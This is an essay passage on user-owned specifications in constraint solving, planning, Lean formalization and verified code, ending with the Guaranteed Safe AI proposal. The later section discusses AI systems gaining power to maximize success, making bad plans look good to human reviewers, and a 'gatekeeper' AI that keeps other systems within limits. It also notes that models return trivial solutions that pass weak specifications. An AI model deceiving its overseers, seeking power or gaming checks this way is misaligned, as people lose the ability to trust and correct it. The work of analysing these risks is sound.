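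Ana's leave can't be expressed with the program's candidates, because none of them is about a particular worker. When question 7 puts Ana on duty on Wednesday, the manager remembers the leave and answers no. The program concludes that whoever works on Monday can't work on Wednesday, which rules out Ben-Caro-Ben-Caro, a rota she would have accepted. She can't get what she wants whatever she answers afterwards. The candidates treat the three workers alike, so any specification made from them that allows a rota at all allows one with Ana on Wednesday. An earlier version of QuAcq could learn wrong rules or break down in such cases. The later version has been proved correct, but only on the assumption that the candidates include everything the user needs.

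Larger lists of candidate rules help, but they lead to more questions and still have gaps. *Efficient Multiple Constraint Acquisition* (2021) notes that these algorithms work with rules about a limited number of variables and don't learn alternatives joined by "or". "Everyone works at least once" concerns every day of the rota together, so a list of rules about pairs of days can't express it.

A program can also ask fewer questions if it learns from old solutions first. If Ana never works on Wednesdays in any of three past rotas, the program can propose a rule that the manager had not thought to write. With so few examples, many patterns are coincidences. *Overcoming Over-Fitting in Constraint Acquisition via Query-Driven Interactive Refinement* (Balafas, Tsouros and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a small Sudoku in which both sample grids happen to have four different numbers on the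 diagonal, which a program would take for a rule. The paper's own program estimates how likely each proposed rule is to be real, then shows the user an example that breaks it. If she accepts the example, the program drops the rule and checks whether it holds for a smaller group of variables. It then asks a final round of questions to find simple rules that are still missing. The paper reports that the questioning stage was crucial to learning accurate models from limited examples.

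Users can also give more than yes-or-no answers. Bessiere and colleagues point out that QuAcq could skip most of its questions about an example if the user named the broken rule. Balafas and colleagues report that LLMACQ, which uses a language model to extract the broken rule from the user's explanation, reduced the number of questions by orders of magnitude. Similarly, *Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback* (2026) notes that agents built on language models may have to search blindly through a large set of possible constraints if the feedback doesn't identify the right one.

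### Asking before acting

A planner's mistakes can be harder to undo than a bad rota, so it may be worth asking the user about side effects first. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) describes a robot that has to turn off a switch. The quickest route crosses a carpet and dirties it. Other routes involve moving a box or opening a door, and the user hasn't said whether any of this is allowed.

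The robot sorts the features of its surroundings into those it may change, those it must not change, and those it is unsure about. It treats the last group as forbidden until the user says otherwise. Ordinary solvers, by contrast, treat any change as allowed unless a constraint forbids it.

The researchers say that asking about every unknown feature would be "unbearably tedious", so the robot works out which answers could affect its plan. It first finds the best plan assuming everything unknown is allowed, and that plan crosses the carpet. It then forbids the carpet and plans again. The new plan involves a box and a door, and the robot continues this process until no new features appear. In the example, the carpet, two boxes and one door are worth asking about, but a third box and another door are not, because no best plan changes them.

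If the robot may interrupt the user only once, to ask about a fixed number of features, it chooses the question with the smallest worst-case regret. Suppose its safe route takes 12 minutes, crossing the carpet would take 4, opening the door would take 9, and it can ask about only one of them. If it asks about the door, the worst case is that the door is forbidden and the carpet would have been allowed. The robot then takes 12 minutes instead of 4, a regret of 8. If it asks about the carpet, the worst case is that the carpet is forbidden and the door would have been allowed. It then takes 12 minutes instead of 9, a regret of only 3, so it asks about the carpet.

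When the robot knows of no safe plan, it needs a different strategy. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) has it ask about one feature at a time until it finds a safe plan or proves that there is none. In one example, one plan changes features 1 and 2, and the other changes features 1 and 3. There is a 50% chance that the robot is allowed to change feature 1, and a 60% chance for each of the others. If it starts with feature 2 or 3, the likeliest to be allowed, it asks 2.24 questions on average. Starting with feature 1 reduces the average to 1.7, because both plans change that feature and a "no" shows that neither is safe.

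APT also required Linus Sebastian to confirm before it removed his desktop, and he did. A question protects users only if they understand what they are agreeing to, and "May I remove your desktop?" would probably have been clearer to him than a long list of package names. This is a reason to limit the number of questions even when the user has plenty of time.

### Faults the user can't see

Hana, the host's sixth guest, is deaf in her right ear and needs her neighbours on her left. The host knows this, but her specification assigns guests to tables, not chairs, so nothing in the six plans she approved could remind her of it. Even if she remembered, she would have to add variables for the chairs to write the rule. The specification doesn't mention steps either, but Ivo's wheelchair caused no such difficulty because the step affects only which table he can sit at.

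All of these methods can vary or display only what the model contains. Zhang and colleagues assume that someone has given the robot a list of features that the user understands. If the model omits the alarm that the outside door sets off, the planner will never query the user about it. Somebody has to notice such effects in a trial run or a realistic simulation and then add them to the model.

People can check a solution against criteria the solver doesn't use. Hahn-Goldberg (2007), in *Defining, Modeling, and Solving a Real University Course Timetabling Problem*, drew up seven measures for judging finished timetables at the University of Toronto's engineering faculty, including the number of days without a lunch break and whether students had time for Friday prayers. She concluded that quality measures in an objective function could not accurately represent what the faculty wanted. A separate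 list of measures is still useful for inspecting a timetable before publication, and people who didn't write the specification can draw it up.

The user must also recognise the fault when she sees it. A manager who has forgotten Ana's leave may approve Ana-Ben-Ana-Ben. In constraint acquisition she would answer yes, and the program would treat her mistake as a fact. Researchers have begun to relax the assumption of a perfect user. *Learning Size Independent Constraint Models from Input Data* (2026) mentions work on questions the user can't answer and on examples that contain errors, though it adds that nobody has yet clearly defined a realistic use for the work on errors.

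Somebody else would often recognise the fault at once. Ana would know that she is away on Wednesday, and Caro would notice that she has no shifts. Constraint acquisition typically assumes that a single authority answers for everyone, according to *Ontology-Mediated Neurosymbolic Constraint Acquisition from Multiple Stakeholders* (2026). The paper proposes collecting constraints from several groups with different priorities and reconciling them. For a rota with three workers, the manager can do much the same by pinning up a draft on Thursday and asking whether anyone objects.

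## Is the specification still the user's when a language model writes it?

The manager no longer has to learn a solver's language to get a rota. She can describe what she needs to a language model, which writes the constraints, and a solver then finds a rota that satisfies them. Language models do similar work in planning and mathematics. They turn the description of a task into an initial state, a goal and perhaps a list of actions for a planner, or turn a conjecture into a formal statement for a proof checker. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (Vaccarino, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) calls language models in this role "formalizers".

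The solver or checker offers the same guarantee as before, but only about the formal text. Suppose the manager adds to her request that "Ben can't work after Caro". Caro takes over Ben's keys on her first day, so he can't open the shop on any later day that week. The language model takes her to mean the very next day, and writes

if xᵢ = Caro, then xᵢ₊₁ ≠ Ben.

Of the 24 rotas, 13 satisfy this rule, but in four of those Ben works two days after Caro, so only nine are useful to the manager. A solver that tries names alphabetically returns Ana-Ben-Ana-Ben, which fits both readings, so nobody notices the mistake. The next week Ben is away on Tuesday as well. With that constraint added, the solver returns Ana-Caro-Ana-Ben, and Ben arrives on Thursday without keys.

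### How accurate are the translations?

Researchers measure accuracy on problems for which an expert has written a formal model, called the reference model. Michailidis, Tsouros and Guns (2025), in *DCP-Bench-Open*, expanded CP-Bench, an earlier set of 101 constraint problems, to 164. They run the program the language model wrote and check that the one solution it returns satisfies the reference model. If the problem has an objective, the solution must also achieve the best possible score. They don't compare the generated model with the reference model directly, because correct models of the same problem can use different variables. *CP-Agent* and *CP-SynC* (Song and Cohen, 2026) also judge the solution, while Vaccarino and colleagues compare only the final answer.

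For planning, Vaccarino and colleagues used the Planetarium benchmark, which supplies the actions, so the language model writes only the initial state and the goal. A program then tests whether what the model wrote is equivalent to the reference, a stricter standard than producing one correct solution.

| Problems | System | Score | What has to be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCP-Bench-Open (164) | GPT-5.1, first attempt | 70.1% | One solution |
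| DCP-Bench-Open (164) | GPT-5.1, ten attempts, then self-review | 91% | One solution |
| CP-Bench, clarified (101) | CP-Agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | One solution |
| CP-SynC's own set (100) | CP-SynC with Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.3% | One solution |
| CP-Bench | Claude Sonnet 4.6, first attempt | 61.6% | The final answer |
| CP-Bench | Claude Sonnet 4.6 with rule-based repair | 79.7% | The final answer |
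| Planetarium (300) | Claude Sonnet 4.6, first attempt | 79.7% | The whole initial state and goal |

The systems used different modelling languages and had different amounts of help, so the table can't rank them. Newer language models will probably score higher.

A program that returns one correct solution can still contain the wrong constraints, as the manager's did in its first week. Michailidis and colleagues tested GPT-5.1's programs for 23 of their problems on several sets of data. The programs solved 18 of the 23 correctly with the data in the request, but only 14 with every set. The researchers think that language models often write details of the example they are given into the program, such as the length of a list.

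CP-Agent got its perfect score after its author, Stefan Szeider, clarified 31 ambiguous problem statements and corrected 19 reference models. One statement called for a "magic square" when the problem was about a magic sequence, a different puzzle. Another gave the positions of some cities without specifying whether to round the distances between them or drop the decimals, which can change the shortest route. The score shows that a language model can translate reliably once an expert has made each request unambiguous, which no one did for the manager who wrote "Ben can't work after Caro."

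Claude Sonnet 4.6 also did better on Planetarium than its score suggests. In 58 of the 300 problems, the description and the reference model disagreed because of faults in the benchmark, and Claude got 239 of the other 242 right. Vaccarino and colleagues traced the faults to the way the benchmark generates its text, and found that they affected exactly half of the 6,172 problems in one of its three domains. People who compile benchmarks also have to match ordinary language to formal text, and they can make mistakes without noticing.

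Short goals seem to be easier to translate than whole models. In *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026) had several language models translate video game testers' informally written goals into PDDL, the standard language for planning problems. Each got more than 92% right, and the best got 96%.

Writing the actions as well leaves more room for mistakes, and researchers don't agree on how to judge the result. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) introduces a benchmark that tests whether a planner can run what the language model wrote. A planning model that leaves out the alarm on the outside door would still pass that test. *PDDLCoder* (2026) says that another benchmark, Text2World, checks the syntax, whether a plan exists and how closely the parts resemble a reference, but not whether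 the plan would work.

### Mistakes that produce no error message

A language model can use the error message from a crash to correct its program, but the solver returns no such message when the program runs and misstates the problem. GPT-5.1's best configuration failed on 15 of the 164 problems in DCP-Bench-Open, and in 13 of these the program ran but produced a wrong solution or none. Song and Cohen also call errors of meaning the main obstacle.

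Vaccarino and colleagues found that having the language model review its own work did more harm than good. Across four language models and five benchmarks, the reviews spoiled 1,006 of 8,559 initially correct translations (11.8%), more than they repaired. On logic problems, the reviewing model found fault with every wrong translation, but also with 90.6% of the correct ones.

Trying again doesn't help much either. On one set of 500 logic problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got about 23% wrong and mostly repeated the same mistakes. Its answers differed across three separate attempts on only seven problems.

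The researchers' own system, DRAGO, uses fixed rules to look for faults. One rule compares the number of objects in a planning model with the number in the request. DRAGO keeps a revision only if the rules then find less wrong with it, and it spoiled just 1.3% of the correct translations. But if the language model drops a constraint, the program may still run without errors and pass every rule. Vaccarino and colleagues call this DRAGO's main blind spot, and this kind of error breaks the acceptance condition.

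### Proving something other than the conjecture

Mathematicians who give conjectures to AI systems often use Lean, a formal language with a checker that accepts a proof only if every step follows. The checker doesn't test whether the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant. Goldbach's conjecture, for instance, is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If the Lean version leaves out "greater than 2", an AI system can disprove it at once, because 2 is not the sum of two primes. Lean will accept the disproof, even though Goldbach's actual conjecture remains open.

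*Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes a library of open problems in Lean, calls such a statement a *misformalization*. The Goldbach example is a translation error. In other cases, the original wording leaves out a detail that experts take for granted, or does not match what its author intended. These are harder for a Lean expert to correct, since she may not know the problem's field.

The library's maintainers regularly run AI systems on its statements, which either solves a problem or leads someone to revise the statement. A stronger prover helps because it finds loopholes in the statements sooner.

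Many of the statements come from the mathematician Paul Erdős, who left hundreds of open problems. In Problem 978, he asked whether, for a polynomial f of degree k, f(n) is "(k−2)-power-free" for infinitely many n, meaning that no prime raised to the power k−2 divides it. If k = 5 and 2³ = 8 divides every value of f, the answer is no, but for a reason unrelated to the real question. Several attempts to formalize the problem exposed gaps in the original statement, and mathematicians added the condition that no prime raised to the power k−2 divides every value of f, along with two restrictions on k.

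After Kevin Barreto obtained a proof of Erdős Problem 728 from an AI system, it was unclear whether the version it settled was the one Erdős had meant. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) reports that the wording on the website that collects these problems was vague. A second AI proof followed, and after some confusion about whether a person had supplied the key idea, mathematicians came to regard the problem as fully resolved by AI. People had to work out what Erdős wanted to decide which version counted, because a proof checker could not do that.

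*LeanMarathon* (2026), which presents a system for turning research papers into Lean proofs, cites Google DeepMind's finding that only 6.5% of 200 AI solutions to Erdős problems it had graded were "meaningfully correct". The paper argues that a complete Lean proof closes this gap. Such a proof rules out faulty reasoning, but Lean would also accept a valid proof of the wrong statement, so somebody still has to read the statement. For *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a benchmark of 68 formal conjectures, one author checked every AI-written statement against the original problem.

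### Verified programs that do nothing useful

Language models can also write a program together with a proof that it is correct. The specification then has a precondition, which defines the valid inputs, and a postcondition, which defines the correct outputs. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) explains that a successful check guarantees a correct output for every valid input, under the formal specification's definitions of "correct" and "valid".

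Suppose a programmer asks for code that sorts a list, and the language model writes the postcondition "the result is in ascending order". A program that always returns an empty list meets it. If the model adds that the result must be as long as the input, a program can still pass by returning a list of zeros. The postcondition also has to require the same items as the input. A bad precondition can do even more damage. If it accepts only lists with fewer than zero items, no input is valid, and every program passes vacuously.

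*A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) gave language models formal specifications in three programming languages and had them write the code and proof. The researchers inspected five random successes for each language and source of problems. About 9% of the inspected specifications were too weak, and another 15% were poor translations of the originals. Where a specification was weak, the models gave trivial solutions, which the checker correctly accepted. The sample was small, and the faults were already in the specifications the models received.

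When the language model writes the specification, the specification also seems to be too weak more often than it is trivial. *Re:Form* (2025) analyses 115 failed attempts in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The specification was too weak in 60 of them and trivial in only four. In the other 51, the verifier couldn't complete the proof. A condition that covers most of what the user wants is much harder to spot as inadequate than a trivial one, such as "the result equals itself".

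More recent results are better. In *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026), 169 of 188 generated specifications (90%) were correct or defensible. Sixteen of these differed from the reference because the reference was faulty. Seven wrong specifications got past a language model acting as judge, and automated testing caught two of them.

A single figure for "verified" programs hides all this. *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (2026) therefore uses 400 problems to measure both whether the verifier accepts the program and whether the specification covers the user's requirements. It finds that specification quality limits the whole process. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) proposes reporting three results: whether the verifier accepts the program, whether the program is tied to the intended specification at all, and whether that specification expresses what the user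 meant.

### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Some researchers hope to make very capable AI systems safe in the same way. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed combining three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks a proof that the system meets the specification in that world model.

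Dalrymple had explained his reasons in a post, *A list of core AI safety problems*. People won't be able to check the plans of a system much cleverer than they are. But requirements and scientific principles are far simpler than engineering blueprints, so people could check the specification and the concepts in the world model, and leave the verifier to check the plan. The specification would rule out catastrophe and perhaps add a few limited tasks, such as supplying clean water, rather than try to cover everything that people value. It would also require only a reasonable probability of success, such as 98%, because a system told to make success as likely as possible can always improve its chances by gaining more power.

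He would use human feedback only to find safety properties that people had forgotten to specify. Reviewers would look at the simulated consequences of a plan and add a requirement if something alarmed them. Their approval would never be the score that the AI system maximizes, so the system would have no incentive to make a bad plan look good. The dinner host found her missing rules in the same way, on a much smaller scale. This process reduces the danger of deception but doesn't remove it, because if people keep adding requirements until a plan no longer alarms them, they still favour plans whose faults they can't see.

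Critics replied that the specification is the hard part. One commenter on the post described a catastrophe in which AI-powered propaganda drives everybody effectively insane. The commenter argued that to rule this out, we would need to specify when an argument misleads people, which might require a full account of human values or of good reasoning. Dalrymple answered that the powerful system would submit only a proof that its plan meets the specification. People would settle questions of value earlier, while drafting the specification with AI assistants no cleverer than humans. He would also penalize plans that take the world far from the course it would otherwise have followed. The commenter then asked how he would define "far", since almost any useful action has effects that spread unpredictably.

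Dalrymple's reply moves the difficulty to an earlier stage, when people have more time and the machines are less clever. That helps, but somebody still has to write the rule about propaganda. He accepts that even the absence of catastrophe is hard to specify, and he told another commenter that the hardest part may be a framework for building the world model. The two difficulties are connected because nobody can write a rule about something the world model leaves out, as with the chairs at the dinner.

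The plan raises the manager's problem again. Dalrymple wants AI systems to do much of the work of formalizing science and linking everyday concepts to physical ones, so the people who audit the specification would depend on definitions that AI systems had largely written.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency took up the idea. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) announced a programme under Dalrymple to build a "gatekeeper" AI that keeps other AI systems within agreed limits, for example when they balance an electricity grid. The programme has since changed direction somewhat. Nora Ammann, now its director, writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the second version of the programme's thesis, that its thinking has evolved since early 2024. On its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA invites applications for a small number of new projects until 31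 October 2026. ARIA also describes a team studying supply chains for medicines. Specifying a supply chain is a much smaller task than specifying the absence of catastrophe, and the work may show whether people can audit specifications of that size.

### Reading it, hearing it back, or trying it out

The ownership argument requires the specification to be the user's, but she needn't have typed it. A client can make a contract her own after a lawyer has drafted it, if she understands the terms and agrees to them. The manager can do the same with constraints that a language model wrote. If she doesn't understand them, the language model may have decided something that matters to her. We can test for this by having another language model write a specification from a different but equally reasonable reading of her request. If she would have preferred the second specification, the optimization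 wasn't wholly hers.

Language models also fill gaps that the user doesn't know about. *SAILOR* (2026) gives the example of someone who asks for the cheapest production plan without mentioning the cost of overtime. The language model may guess a figure, and the plan will then be the best answer to a different problem from the one the user posed. SAILOR finds numbers in the program that the request doesn't support, changes them to see which ones affect the result most, and asks the user about those. Most optimization benchmarks assume complete requests, as *Ask Before You Optimize* (2026) points out, so the accuracy scores above barely measure this problem.

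A user who can read the formal text should read it, because the solver uses only that text. The manager could probably learn to read three inequalities, but a hospital planner could not read thousands of lines, and even experts overlook things. Formal Conjectures describes correct formalization without a proof as notoriously difficult.

Most users will depend on a translation back into ordinary language. *ORPilot* (2026) presents a system that interviews the user and then summarizes the objective, the decisions and the constraints for her to correct. She approves this summary before the system writes the formal model, so a mistake in the model can still get through. It would be safer to translate the finished constraints back, using a program without access to the original request. A program with access might repeat the manager's own wording, "Ben can't work after Caro", and she would agree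 with it. Without access, it would produce "Ben never works on the day after Caro", and she could see the mistake.

She can also understand every word of a rule and still miss what it does. Suppose she asks the language model to share the days fairly, and it writes that nobody may work more than two days. The rule sounds fair when it is read back to her. But the ban on working two days running already guarantees this, so the new rule has no effect. The solver keeps returning Ana-Ben-Ana-Ben, and she would learn more from looking at that rota than from hearing the rule.

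Examples are most useful when chosen to expose a disagreement. Given two translations of the request about Ben and Caro, a solver can search for a rota that one allows and the other forbids. It might find Ana-Caro-Ana-Ben, and a "no" from the manager would show that she meant the translation that forbids it. In *ORSMT*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use an SMT solver in this way to compare the mathematics that a language model writes with the program it writes for the same problem. They tested the method on 18,204 outputs from older language models. For 343 of the 4,931 outputs with a correct answer, it did not confirm that the mathematics and the program matched.

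However, two translations can agree and both be wrong. If the manager never mentioned Ana's leave, neither translation will include it, and comparing them won't reveal the omission. To catch it, the manager still needs to read ordinary example rotas or ask Ana.

Each method therefore meets a different requirement of ownership. The translation back shows her which rules she is agreeing to, and the examples show her what those rules allow. If she approves constraints that she can't read and hasn't tried out, she has endorsed them only as Linus Sebastian endorsed the removal of his desktop, by confirming a change he didn't understand.
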